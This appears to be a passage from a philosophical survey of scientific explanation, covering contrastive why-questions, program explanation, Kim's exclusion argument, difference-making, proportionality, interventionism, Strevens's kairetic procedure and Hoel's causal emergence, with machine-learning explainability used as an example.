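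### Are all explanations contrastive?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel thought that every explanation has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. Their main argument is that we can't tell what would answer a why-question until we know its foil. "That's where the money is" answers one reading of the priest's question well but doesn't answer the other. If the words "why do you rob banks?" don't settle which answer is right, they don't seem to specify a single thing to explain.

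Räz argues against this view using examples from machine learning. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems, usually use "contrastive" in the "rather than" sense. For example, they might tell someone whose loan application failed which small change would have got it approved. Räz thinks such explanations are useful, but says the applicant can also ask why she got the result she did. If the system uses a simple formula with a few variables, and she only wants to know how it turns applications into decisions, stating the formula answers her question completely without mentioning an alternative decision.

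Räz also warns that choosing a foil can leave out what most needs explaining. Comparing two applications takes the system for granted, but the applicant may want to know why the bank used this model rather than one that would have approved her loan, or why its engineers trained it on these data rather than others. He therefore recommends contrasts between models and between sets of data, as well as between inputs.

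Defenders of foils can reply that the formula seems to be a complete answer only because it covers every contrast between her application and another one. Ylikoski likewise defines a complete explanation as one that explains a fact against all possible foils, and he thinks giving one would in practice mean describing the whole causal history. His claim is about what an explanation can achieve, whether or not the person asking has a foil in mind. If that is what contrastivism means, the two sides disagree about very little, since both can accept that a plain why-question asks for the answers to many contrastive ones. Räz's warning about badly chosen foils is good advice on either view.

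### One question or two

Changing the foil changes the question. Jackson and Pettit instead claimed that two answers to the same question can carry different information. Ylikoski thinks their examples involve two questions, and that Jackson and Pettit missed this because they did not state the foils.

He illustrates this with the smell of a cigar. One explanation is that someone lit a cigar in the room. Another lists the molecules that reached his nose, with their routes and speeds. According to Ylikoski, the first explains why he smelled a cigar rather than not smelling one, while the second explains why he smelled it exactly as he did rather than slightly differently. If a few molecules had taken another route, he would still have smelled a cigar, but he might have smelled it slightly differently.

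The flask fits this pattern. The boiling explains why it cracked rather than staying whole, and molecule 417 explains why it cracked exactly when and how it did. Ylikoski also discusses Richard Miller's explanation of why stainless steel replaced carbon steel in knives. Stainless steel kept its edge better, and its relative cost fell in the 1920s, so firms that didn't switch could not have stayed in business for long. To explain the exact timing of the change, we would need to know what individual executives decided, but we don't need this to explain why stainless steel eventually replaced carbon steel.

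This improves on saying only that there are two kinds of information, because we can now tell when a detail is irrelevant and see why a historian of the industry and an economist need not be competing. Ylikoski agrees with Jackson and Pettit that detail does not in itself make an explanation better, but complains that they never say why the information they describe is explanatory.

The cough example is harder to redescribe. Suppose we ask why the conductor stopped the concert rather than carrying on. "John coughed" and "someone coughed" both answer this question, with the same foil. We can't treat "John coughed" as the answer to a different question, about exactly how she stopped, because a similar cough from Mary at the same moment would have made her stop in exactly the same way. We could ask why John's cough rather than Mary's stopped the concert, but that question already includes the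 cause, and the answer is just that Mary didn't cough. So this example does seem to involve one question with two answers.

We would also lose comparative information if we kept only the "rather than" questions. From their answers we learn what made the difference between the fact and the foil, for example that the flask would have stayed whole if the water had been cool. Comparative information covers what would have happened if the water had still been boiling but other things had been different. Ylikoski himself relies on it when he says that other executives would have switched to stainless steel if these ones had not.

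The two kinds of answer can also differ. John's cough could make the difference between a conductor stopping and carrying on, even if the conductor would have ignored Mary's.

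## How a property can matter without doing the causal work

Jackson and Pettit accepted much of the objection that the molecules cracked the flask while the boiling did nothing. In *Program Explanation: A General Perspective* (1990), they argued that a property can be causally relevant to an event without helping to produce it.

They came to this idea through a puzzle about thoughts, as Demeter (2002) recounts in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers isn't H₂O. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have brains in the same state (ignoring the water in the brains themselves), even though she thinks about water and her double thinks about the other liquid. When she reaches for a glass, the state of her brain seems to account for the movement of her arm, which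 leaves no obvious role for the content of her thought.

Jackson and Pettit later applied their answer to many other properties. *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007) therefore treats it both as a solution to the problem of how minds make a difference to the physical world and as an account of explanation in the special sciences, which are the sciences other than basic physics, such as biology, psychology and economics.

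### Four assumptions that leave only physics

Jackson and Pettit began with four assumptions, each of which looks reasonable on its own:

1. A causal explanation of an event must cite a property that is causally relevant to it.
2. One way for a property to be causally relevant is to be causally efficacious, which means that an instance of the property helps to produce the event, and does so because it is an instance of that property.
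3. A property F is not efficacious in producing an event E if three conditions hold together:
   - there is a different property G such that F helps to produce E only if G does;
   - F does not help to produce G, as an earlier link in a chain helps to produce a later one;
   - F does not combine with G to produce E, as two people combine to push a car.
4. Being efficacious is the only way to be causally relevant.

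The second and third conditions keep the test from ruling out ordinary causes that operate alongside others. In Lewis's car crash, the driver's drinking led to the swerve, and the ice combined with the bald tyre, so the test rules out neither the drinking nor the ice. But a property that meets all three conditions would count as a cause of the event only if G did, and it neither brings about G nor combines with G to produce the event.

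Unemployment seems to be a property of this kind. It helps to produce a rise in crime only if the circumstances of particular people help to produce it. It doesn't cause the warehouse worker to be out of work, since his being out of work is part of it. Nor does it act alongside his debts as a further cause of his crime. It is therefore not efficacious by the third assumption and not relevant by the fourth, so no causal explanation of the crime can cite it, by the first.

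The same reasoning applies to the worker's debts and resentment, with states of his brain playing the part of G, and then to his brain cells and their molecules. Only properties at the lowest level would still count as causes, perhaps the mass and charge of the smallest particles. Biology, psychology, economics and most of chemistry would contain no causal explanations.

Jackson and Pettit thought that these sciences clearly explain things causally, so one of the assumptions had to be false. They kept the test for efficacy and rejected the fourth assumption.

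### The peg and the uranium

One of their examples is a square peg that won't go through a round hole, which Putnam had already used in 1975. He described a board with a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter, and a cubical peg one sixteenth of an inch smaller than the square hole. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought that the peg's shape and rigidity explain this, and that calculating where every particle goes would only obscure the explanation. Ross (2020) notes in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective* that philosophers have used similar claims that lower-level descriptions lose generality to argue that the special sciences are autonomous.

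But does the squareness help block the peg? The peg's diagonal is about 1.33 inches, so its corners stick out past the rim of the round hole at any angle. On each attempt, particular bits of wood catch on the rim. Let F be the squareness of the peg, and G the position and hardness of those bits.

The peg's squareness (F) helps to stop it only if its hard wooden corners (G) do, because a peg with soft foam corners would squeeze through. The squareness does not help to produce the corners, since the peg isn't square first and then given corners as a result. The squareness also adds no force to the resistance of the wood. All three conditions hold, so the squareness is not efficacious.

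According to Jackson and Pettit, the peg's squareness is still relevant because it ensures that some hard bit of wood will catch on the rim. A round peg of the same width would have gone through. But squareness ensures this only in combination with the peg's size and rigidity. A square peg 0.7 inches across has a diagonal of 0.99 inches, so it would just fit through a one-inch hole.

In their other example, a piece of uranium emits radiation because some of its atoms are decaying. Here F is the property of having some decaying atoms, and G is the decay of the particular atoms that decayed. F helps to produce the radiation only if G does, but F isn't an earlier cause of G, and it doesn't add to the radiation G produces. So F is not efficacious, but it ensures that some particular atoms are decaying, and their decay is efficacious.

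Some properties only make it very probable that an efficacious property is present, and Jackson and Pettit thought this was enough to make them causally relevant. A gram of uranium-238 contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, of which about 12,000 decay in an average second. Nothing guarantees that any atom will decay in the next second, but the chance that none will is negligible. Being a gram of uranium is therefore also relevant to the radiation.

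In their terminology, a property *programs for* an event when its presence ensures, or makes very probable, the presence of some property that produces the event. A process explanation cites the property that produced the event, while a program explanation cites the one that programmed for it. A program explanation gives comparative information because it covers other ways the event could have come about.

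The name comes from a comparison with computers. A program for sorting a list ensures that the machine will put the names in alphabetical order, while the circuits do the work of moving them. The comparison is apt if we think of the program as a specification that many machines could meet. The copy stored in a particular machine fits less well, because it is a pattern of electric charge that the processor reads, which makes it one of the causes of the result. The peg has no stored instruction to be square and needed no programmer, and its squareness did not come before the arrangement of the wood and guide it.

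### Which level does the work?

If only properties at the lowest level of physics are efficacious, nobody has ever given a process explanation of a burglary or a fever. Jackson and Pettit accepted that most explanations would then be program explanations, but they also allowed a relative version of the distinction, in which any level can serve as the process level for those above it. In Demeter's sequence, mental properties count as efficacious relative to social ones, neurological properties relative to mental ones, and biochemical properties relative to neurological ones.

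One advantage of the relative version is that it doesn't require a lowest level. If every part of matter turned out to have smaller parts, the absolute version would imply that no property is efficacious. It would then follow that no property programs either, because a property programs by ensuring that an efficacious one is present.

The relative version also has a problem. Suppose a psychologist says that the man's resentment produced the burglary, and a neurologist says that the resentment only programmed for it. Both can be right, because each has chosen a different level as the one at which causes produce their effects. But then "produced" no longer names a special relation in the world that higher-level properties lack, and we may wonder why the original test was a reason to deny that squareness is efficacious.

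### Kim's exclusion problem

The best-known opponent of this approach is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued against non-reductive physicalism. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies divide that view into three claims: the properties studied by the special sciences are not identical to physical properties, but they supervene on them, and they are causes and effects. Kim argued that nobody can hold all three.

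Suppose a mental property M, such as the intention to raise an arm, causes the arm to rise. Kim assumed that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some physical property P, presumably the brain state on which M supervenes, is also enough to raise the arm. He then applied what he called the exclusion principle: if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. So M did not cause the arm to rise, contrary to what we supposed. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that M is P, but that is reductive physicalism.

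Versions of the principle usually make an exception for overdetermination, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. List and Menzies doubt that the exception applies here. One can ask whether the victim would have died if only one of them had fired, but not what would have happened if the brain had been in state P without the intention M, because P guarantees M.

Kim believed that the problem depends on very little metaphysics. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley 2002) quotes him as writing that it "arises from the very notion of causal explanation" and from an ordinary understanding of causes.

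Kim thought program explanation was much the same as supervenient causation, a view he had once held. On that view, a higher-level property F counts as a cause of another, F*, if F supervenes on G, F* supervenes on G*, and G really causes G*. Kim came to think that F does no causal work in such cases. A property that has no effects of its own is *epiphenomenal*, and he thought it could at most carry information about the underlying process. For Kim, "the peg was square" indicates that something stopped the peg, but the squareness itself did not stop it.

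Demeter argues that Jackson and Pettit's view differs from Kim's, although Jackson agreed with Kim that it didn't. One difference is that Kim's view needs a lowest level of physics where the real causing happens. The other is that Kim held that a person's psychological properties depend only on what she is made of, so two people with identical brains must be psychologically identical, while Jackson and Pettit's theory was meant to also cover thoughts that depend on the surroundings, as in Twin Earth cases. Demeter is right about these differences, but they don't answer Kim's charge, because a theory can cover more properties than Kim's and still imply that none of them has effects.

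A better answer distinguishes two senses of "informative." A speedometer is informative because somebody can read it. Squareness is informative in the further sense that whether the peg sticks depends on it, even if nobody had ever looked at the peg. Jackson and Pettit can agree that squareness produces nothing but insist that this dependence is a fact about pegs and holes, and that an explanation reports it.

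The exclusion argument also has a probabilistic version. G *screens off* F from E if F makes no difference to the probability of E once we take G into account, or Pr(E | F and G) = Pr(E | G). Let E be the peg's sticking, F its squareness and G the exact arrangement of all its particles. Once we know G, learning that the peg is square doesn't change the probability that it sticks, because any peg with that arrangement is square. "F and G" and "G" therefore describe exactly the same cases, and the equation would hold however much squareness mattered. To find out whether squareness matters, we have to vary the arrangement, first keeping the peg square and then changing its shape.

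### Is ensuring enough?

If the peg sticks in every arrangement that keeps it square, its squareness programs for the outcome. But this invariance doesn't guarantee relevance. Suppose a priest has blessed the peg. Every way of being a blessed square peg of that size also stops it from going through, so being blessed and square programs for the outcome just as well as being square does, even though the blessing is clearly irrelevant.

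A property can also be relevant even if the effect usually doesn't follow it. The driver's drunkenness was surely relevant to Lewis's car crash, but most drunk drivers get home without crashing. A defender of program explanation could reply that being drunk made a crash very probable given the ice, the bald tyre and the blind corner. That may be true, but the probability then depends on which circumstances we hold fixed.

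*Playing Pong with the Mind?* presses a related objection with the video game Pong, in which players bat a ball back and forth across a screen. It argues that Pettit's model implies causation even where the relation between two events is intuitively epiphenomenal. In a software version of the game, the ball turns back when its image meets the image of the paddle, but neither image affects the other. The computer stores the positions as numbers, compares them, reverses the ball's direction and draws the result. The game would carry on as before if someone switched off the screen. Yet the meeting of the images seems to program for the turn, because when they meet, something is nearly always present that will turn the ball around.

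We could exclude the images by requiring that the property that causes the effect *realize* the programming property. The lit patches on the screen realize the meeting of the images, but they don't turn the ball around. The stored numbers turn it around, but the images are an effect of those numbers and not a coarser description of them. This requirement seems right for Pong, but it doesn't help with the blessed peg, because the same wood that realizes its being blessed and square also stops it.

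Bliss and Fernández raise another objection in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*. They argue that Jackson and Pettit overlooked the difference between higher-level and higher-order properties. They think the account can explain the autonomy of explanations that cite the former but not of most explanations that cite the latter. On a common way of drawing this distinction, a higher-level property belongs to a whole made of parts, as squareness belongs to the peg. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that meets a condition, and the same thing has both properties. Lewis's Walt, for example, has antibodies and also has the higher-order property of having something that protects him from smallpox. The label covers more than one idea, and Bliss and Fernández had earlier distinguished three notions of a second-order property in *Causal Inheritance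 and Second-Order Properties* (2008).

There is at least one good reason to treat the two kinds differently. Showing that a square peg of a certain size must catch on the rim takes some geometry, whereas it follows from the meaning of "immune" that someone immune to smallpox has something that protects him from it. If programming requires only that one property ensure another, Walt's immunity programs for his staying healthy by definition. His immunity explains more when the effect isn't part of the definition, as when it explains why the hospital could send him to work on the smallpox ward.

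The same caution applies to the colleague's sentence about the network. If "treats longer answers as better" just means "is in some state that makes it pick longer answers", the property ensures the choice merely by definition. On the functional reading, whether the property ensures the choice depends on what else affects the network's choice.

### Making the higher-level property a cause

List and Menzies offer a bolder reply to Kim. They think that higher-level properties can be causes in the full sense, because to cause something is to make a difference to it. Their definition has two conditions. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

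- (i) in all the closest worlds where F is present, G is present; and
- (ii) in all the closest worlds where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose that a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg and above and does nothing at lower doses. The available doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. List and Menzies ask what made the difference:

| Candidate cause | Condition (i) | Condition (ii) |
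|---|---|---|
| A dose above 50 mg | Fails: patients on 100 mg stay ill | Holds |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | Holds | Fails: patients on 200 mg recover too |
| A dose of at least 150 mg | Holds | Holds |

The first condition rules out causes that are too vague, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. Stephen Yablo had earlier proposed a similar requirement, called proportionality. The second condition also rules out being both blessed and square as the cause of the peg's sticking. In the closest worlds where the peg isn't both, it may only lack the blessing, and then it still sticks.

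List and Menzies had to depart from Lewis to make condition (i) work. Lewis held that no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself, which makes condition (i) automatically true whenever F and G are both actually present. "A dose above 50 mg" would pass simply because this patient took 150 mg and recovered. List and Menzies therefore let worlds that differ from ours only in unimportant ways count as equally close.

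Their main example comes from Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with about 12.5% by chance. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing in the individual neurons can give the same average. So the intention to reach for a particular piece of fruit has many possible realizers.

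Suppose the monkey has this intention, its neurons fire in pattern N, and it reaches for the fruit. Under the exclusion principle, N is the cause. List and Menzies argue that N fails condition (ii), because if the neurons hadn't fired in exactly that pattern, they would have fired in a slightly different one that realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. The intention meets both conditions, so on their account it caused the reaching and N did not.

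This doesn't happen in every system. Suppose a mental property M makes a difference to some behaviour, and N realizes M. To test whether N also makes a difference, we look at the closest worlds without N. In those where M is absent too, the behaviour doesn't occur, because M makes a difference to it. The result therefore depends on the worlds where M has another realizer. If the behaviour occurs in none of them, both M and N are causes. If it occurs in at least one, N is not a cause. List and Menzies call this second case *downwards exclusion*, since the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level property as a cause. The relation between M and the behaviour is then *realization-insensitive*, which List and Menzies think researchers in the special sciences generally expect of their causal claims.

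A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one, as Kim describes. If a monkey makes a very specific movement when and only when its neurons fire in pattern N, then N causes the movement and the intention doesn't, because other patterns that realize the same intention would not produce that movement. No general principle therefore settles which level contains the cause, and each system has to be investigated.

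Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of this general kind shows that multiple realization doesn't prevent a property from being causally relevant. She prefers a version by James Woodward, who also thinks of causes as difference-makers.

The monkey example supports mental causes less strongly than List and Menzies suggest. The average firing rate of a group of neurons is a neural property. If each intention goes with its own pattern of averages, that pattern makes as much difference to the reaching as the intention does. In that case, the example shows that the exact sequence of firing is too specific to be the cause, but not that the cause is mental rather than neural. A reductionist could say that the intention is identical to the pattern of averages. Mäki's complaint about John's cough also applies here, since the general fact that counts as the cause may still be a fact about the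 parts.

The result also depends on which worlds count as close. If the monkey had no intention to reach in the closest worlds without pattern N, N would meet condition (ii), and both N and the intention would be causes. List and Menzies acknowledge that the choice of worlds varies with context and discipline. Economists, for instance, sometimes require a causal relation to hold even when what people know changes.

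### Does "relevant" have to mean "causing"?

Kim would have rejected the definition because he thought causing something means producing it, which he regarded as more than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that the effect would follow under many background conditions, a man who takes contraceptive pills would count as producing his own failure to become pregnant.

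This is a good objection to one definition of production, but some philosophers use others, such as a transfer of energy or momentum. Production also seems necessary to describe cases with a backup cause, as when Suzy breaks the window while Billy stands by with a second rock. List and Menzies set these cases aside, though they are where production and difference-making differ most clearly. Their definition can imply that the bits of wood caught on the rim didn't cause the peg to stick, because other bits would have caught if someone had turned it. Most people would probably rather say that those bits of wood stopped the peg and that its squareness explains why something was bound to stop it.

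That is close to what Jackson and Pettit had said in 1990. In 2017 Pettit replied to List and Menzies in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, comparing programming with difference-making. A higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realizer gives rise to the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so. It makes a difference if, in addition, its absence programs for the absence of the effect. On these definitions, anyone who thinks that higher-level properties make a difference already accepts that they program.

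Pettit's definition is close to List and Menzies's, but his covers any possible realizer, while theirs covers only the closest worlds. If an intention leads to an action only when pattern N realizes it, and a monkey's brain uses pattern N in all the closest worlds where it has that intention, then the intention can make a difference by List and Menzies's definition without programming for the action by Pettit's. Programming is the more demanding condition in this respect, because the effect must also occur with realizers found only in more distant worlds.

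For many purposes it doesn't matter whether we call a programming property a cause. Somebody who wants to get the peg through the hole should plane off its corners either way. But it matters a good deal for non-reductive physicalism, whose third claim is that higher-level properties are causes. List and Menzies can keep that claim for many systems, while Jackson and Pettit have to replace it with the claim that such properties are relevant. It may also matter to how we think about our own actions. If someone's intention only ensured that her brain contained something that would raise her arm, she may feel that this falls short of having raised it on purpose, though Jackson and Pettit would say that she shouldn't have wanted anything more.

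Either way, Lewis's doubt that a property like Walt's protection could cause anything loses some of its force. Jackson and Pettit can grant that the network's preference for longer answers produced nothing, because a property can be relevant to an outcome without producing it. The engineer's colleague would still need evidence that nearly all networks with this preference would have picked the paragraph, whatever their weights.

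## How much detail a good explanation should contain

Jackson and Pettit argued only that a coarse explanation can add something to a fine one. Several other philosophers think the coarse one is sometimes better, and that adding detail would make it worse. Anyone who claims this needs a rule for which details to leave out and when to stop. Without such a rule, the reasoning that favours "the water was boiling" over a story about molecule 417 might equally favour "something happened that was enough to crack the flask".

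### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo proposed the best-known rule for how much detail an explanation should contain in 1992. In his example, a pigeon is trained to peck at red cards and ignore cards of any other colour. It sees a scarlet card and pecks. Because the card was scarlet, it was also red and coloured. Which of these facts caused the pecking?

Yablo thought that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which involves two requirements:

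- The cause must be enough for the effect. If it had been present in a different specific form, the effect would still have occurred.
- The effect must have required the cause. If something less specific had been present without it, the effect would not have occurred.

Redness meets both conditions. The pigeon would still have pecked if the card had been crimson, so the pecking didn't require scarlet. But it would have ignored a card of most other colours, such as green, so being coloured wasn't enough. List and Menzies's account of difference-making leads to the same conclusion for much the same reasons.

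The verdict on scarlet is hard to accept if it means that the card's being scarlet did not cause the pecking at all, since the card was red by being scarlet. A more cautious view, roughly the one James Woodward defends, is that scarlet and red are both causes, but "because it was red" is the better explanation.

### Interventions and what-if questions

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, sets out Woodward's interventionist account before criticizing it. On this account, X causes Y if, in at least some background circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, but it need not be one that anybody could carry out. Tickling causes laughter, for example, because starting to tickle people who are neither furious nor unconscious changes whether they laugh.

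To explain an event, we need a general causal claim and a statement of what happened. Andrew, like some other people, sneezes in bright light. We can explain his sneeze by saying that direct sunlight affects whether he sneezes, and that he had just walked into it. According to Woodward, this explains the sneeze because we can use it to answer a "what if things had been different?" question, in this case whether Andrew would have sneezed in the shade. The more of these questions an explanation lets us answer, the deeper it is.

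This standard on its own favours detail. A driver who knows only that pressing the pedal makes the car go faster can say what would have happened if she hadn't pressed it. A mechanic who knows all the parts between the pedal and the wheels can also say what would have happened if the fuel line had been blocked.

Woodward therefore added a version of proportionality. An explanation should show accurately when the effect would have been different, and it should not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. Describing the cause as "red or not red" passes this test. A chart of the pigeon's response to each of two hundred shades fails it, because moving from scarlet to crimson does not change the response.

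### Scarlet or cyan?

Franklin-Hall objects that the test doesn't favour red over scarlet. "Because the card was scarlet" is incomplete until we say what the alternative was. If the alternative is "not scarlet", the explanation is faulty, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. But if the alternative is cyan, each state of the cause goes with a different state of the effect, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan. The scarlet explanation then passes the test, as the explanation that contrasts red with not red does.

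The trick works for almost anything. One describes the cause in as much detail as one likes, then picks a single, equally detailed alternative under which the outcome would not have happened. If a car crashed on a bend at 50 mph, and would have crashed at any speed above 30, "50 rather than 20" passes the test as well as "over 30 rather than not".

The obvious reply is that "scarlet or cyan" leaves out nearly every card. Franklin-Hall calls the missing requirement *exhaustivity*: the states of the cause should cover all the circumstances that would bring about the effect or prevent it. This requirement favours "red" over "scarlet", but it also favours explanations much broader than "red". The pigeon would presumably also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electric current. "The card was red, or someone fed the pigeon, or tickled it, or stimulated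 its cerebellum" should therefore be a better explanation still, because it covers more circumstances. Likewise, an ecologist explaining a shortage of rabbits could not just cite a boom in foxes, but would have to say that there was a boom in foxes, or a flood, or an outbreak of rabbit flu, or an earthquake that buried the warrens. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this high-level suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they tell us almost nothing about what happened.

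Woodward also values *stability*. A causal relationship is more stable when it depends on fewer background conditions, which seems to favor a shorter list over an exhaustive one. The pigeon responds to red cards only if there is enough light and its optic nerves are intact, and it may respond to food only if air carries the smell. The long list depends on all these conditions together, so it is less stable. The best explanation might balance stability against exhaustivity.

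Unfortunately, one can write the conditions into the list: "the card was red and the light was good and the nerves were intact, or there was food and the air was moving, and so on." The completed list covers every circumstance and depends on no background conditions. It scores as highly as possible on every standard, so no standard has to be traded off against another, but we learn little more from it than that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks.

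Two other replies restrict which variables an explainer may use. The first allows only natural properties, which would exclude "red or tickled". But we would then need a way to tell which properties are natural, and Franklin-Hall suspects that philosophers would copy the list from whatever scientists already mention. The second, suggested by John Campbell, prefers variables that we can control. We can change what someone does much more easily by talking to her than by adjusting her neurons, which might be why we explain her behaviour psychologically. But on this view, a new surgical technique could make an existing explanation worse. The view would also give little reason to prefer higher-level explanations of a neural network, since researchers can set the value of any neuron they like.

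I would not give up on exhaustivity so quickly, some defenders might say, because the question that someone asks often settles which circumstances matter.

If the trainer wants to know how the pigeon responds to her cards, the range of possibilities includes every card and no tickling. "Scarlet or cyan" leaves out most of that range and the longer list adds nothing, so red is the right level for her question. A vet who wonders what sets off the pecking needs the longer list. Franklin-Hall doubts that anyone can restrict the possibilities in a principled way, and she is probably right if that means without considering what anyone wants to know. There may therefore be no level that is right for the event itself.

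### When further detail makes no difference

In later work, Woodward put less weight on proportionality and introduced the idea of *conditional irrelevance*. Let H be a higher-level variable, such as whether the card is red, and let L be a lower-level one, such as its exact shade. L is irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on H, if changing L makes no difference to E as long as H stays the same. In symbols, for any two values *l*₁ and *l*₂ of L that go with the same value of H,

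Pr(E | do(L = *l*₁)) = Pr(E | do(L = *l*₂)),

where "do" means that someone sets the variable by an intervention. Once we know that the card is red, it doesn't matter whether it is scarlet or crimson. H must also make a difference to E, or we could ignore both.

An experiment could show a claim of conditional irrelevance to be false, unlike the screening-off argument against squareness, because we can change the shade while keeping the card red. If the pigeon pecked at scarlet but not at crimson, the exact shade would matter even among red cards.

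Conditional irrelevance also makes Franklin-Hall's trick harder to perform, provided that L covers all the shades and not just scarlet and cyan. But it doesn't prevent the overshooting, because once we know that something on the long list has happened, it makes no difference to the pecking whether it was a red card or a tickle. The condition also shows only that we lose nothing about E by leaving the shade out, which gives no reason to think that mentioning the shade makes an explanation worse.

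This condition is also rarely met exactly. A few thin flasks survive boiling water because of how their molecules happen to move, so someone who relies on the temperature has to say how much error she will accept.

### Taking the details out

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens gives a procedure for removing detail from an explanation. We start with true statements about an event's causes that together imply the event, in a way that mirrors how it came about. We then delete or weaken the statements as long as they still imply the event. Whatever causes the remaining statements describe made a difference to the event.

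Suppose a shelf collapses under any load above 20 kg. On Tuesday Anna puts a green 31.4 kg stove on it, and it collapses. The collapse still follows if we delete Anna, Tuesday and the colour of the stove, and replace "31.4 kg" with "more than 20 kg". It no longer follows if we use "more than 15 kg" instead, because the shelf would have held a 16 kg stove. So we should stop removing detail at "more than 20 kg".

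This gives a clear reason for removing detail and a point at which to stop, but it seems to allow Franklin-Hall's long lists. "The load was over 20 kg, or someone sawed through the brackets" is weaker than "the load was over 20 kg", and the collapse still follows from it. Strevens rules out such lists by requiring *cohesion*, which means that all the ways the description could be true must involve similar causal processes. Loads of 21 kg and 31 kg break the shelf in much the same way, but a saw breaks it differently. For the same reason, we can't combine red cards with tickling.

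Cohesion does what Woodward's standards could not, but it seems to rule out higher-level explanations in the cases where they looked most useful. "The machine copied the file" seems to fail the test because magnetic and electronic storage work so differently, and we would have to say which kind of machine it was. A defender of cohesion could judge similarity at a higher level, where both machines do the same thing, but then she has already chosen the level that the procedure was supposed to find.

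Strevens has called the whole difficulty the Goldilocks problem, since an explanation can have too much detail or too little.

### How leaving something out could add anything

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley thinks that we don't have to trade detail against generality. As the cough example showed, a more specific condition gives a stronger statement of what happened, which Bradley calls the base, but a weaker general claim, which he calls the link. He argues that both should be as informative as possible. On his view, the best explanation of the pecking is that the card was scarlet and that the pigeon pecks at any red card. We should include the detail in the base and omit it only from the "if" part of the link.

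This also makes the long list less of a problem, since it was a poor explanation only because it had to serve as both link and base. "If the card is red, or someone feeds or tickles the pigeon, it pecks" is a stronger claim than one about red cards alone, and it does no harm as a link because the base still includes the fact that there was a scarlet card.

Bradley thinks that only some moves to a higher level make the link stronger. To explain why someone died after swallowing cyanide, we could say that "cyanide causes death". "Substances in the cyano group cause death" would be more informative because it covers other chemicals, but "poisons cause death" would be less informative because a poison is by definition something that harms organisms. He therefore rejects a general preference for higher levels and regards his view as a step towards the unity of science, which includes the idea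 that fundamental physics explains things better than other sciences do.

However, strength can't be all that matters. Clarke imagines that Eve hallucinates after taking mescaline, and that any dose over 1,000 mg would have had this effect on her. "She took over 1,000 mg and is a lawyer" is true and stronger than "she took over 1,000 mg", but it is a worse explanation. Bradley could say that Eve's job is worth knowing but doesn't belong in the explanation. He would then need to say what does belong, which seems to require a notion of relevance that he hoped to do without.

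Clarke uses the example to explain how being told less can help us understand an event better, which is puzzling if understanding an event means knowing something, such as its causes. His solution is that explanations usually suggest more than they state. "She took exactly 2,500 mg" suggests that Eve would have hallucinated at that dose and not if she had taken none. "She took over 1,000 mg" suggests that she would have hallucinated at any dose above 1,000 mg and at none below it. The vaguer sentence states less about her dose but conveys more about what other doses would have done. Mentioning her job makes the explanation worse because it suggests something false, for example that she would have been fine if she had been a teacher.

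Clarke concludes that Jackson and Pettit were wrong that the more specific statement gives more contrastive information. He thinks the vaguer one gives more information of both kinds. But "exactly 2,500 mg" rules out more histories, including all those in which she took 1,500 mg. Jackson and Pettit seem to be right about what the sentences state, and Clarke about what they suggest.

If Clarke is right, leaving out the exact dose adds nothing in itself. One could give both the dose and the threshold by saying "she took 2,500 mg, and anything over 1,000 mg would have done it". A simpler description can also help by being easier for people to use. Clarke compares *Q* > *W* with (√*Q* + √*W*)(√*Q* − √*W*) > 0, where *Q* is the heat that enters a chamber of gas and *W* is the work the gas does. The two are mathematically equivalent, but only the first lets most people see at a glance that the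 gas gains energy when *Q* is 3 and *W* is 2. A perfect reasoner would not benefit from the simpler form.

### Measuring the gain

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, claims that a coarser description can be more informative in a sense that doesn't depend on what people find easy. He measures the gain with information theory and calls it *causal emergence*.

Consider a system that is always in one of *n* states and moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. An experimenter picks a state at random, with a chance of 1/*n* for each, and puts the system into it. Its *effective information* is how much the next state tells us, on average, about which state she picked. If C is the state she picks and E is the next state, then

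EI = H(E) − H(E | C).

H(E) is our uncertainty about the next state, and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know C. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

In one of Hoel's examples, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. If it is in the eighth, it stays there.

In the detailed description, the experimenter picks each state with probability 1/8. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the eight, so H(E) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she picked one of the first seven, log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty remain, and if she picked the eighth, none remains. So H(E | C) ≈ 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, and the effective information is about 0.54 bits.

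We can group the first seven states as A and call the eighth B. Each always leads to itself. The experimenter picks each with a chance of 1/2, so H(E) = 1 bit. Once we know what she picked, no uncertainty remains, so the effective information is 1 bit, nearly twice as much as before.

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. If the line scrambles seven of eight signals, a sender may get more information through by using only two signals that the listener can tell apart. Grouping states can also help when nothing is random, if many states lead to the same next state. In one such network of six logic gates, Hoel finds 2.43 bits in the detailed description and 3 bits in the best grouped one.

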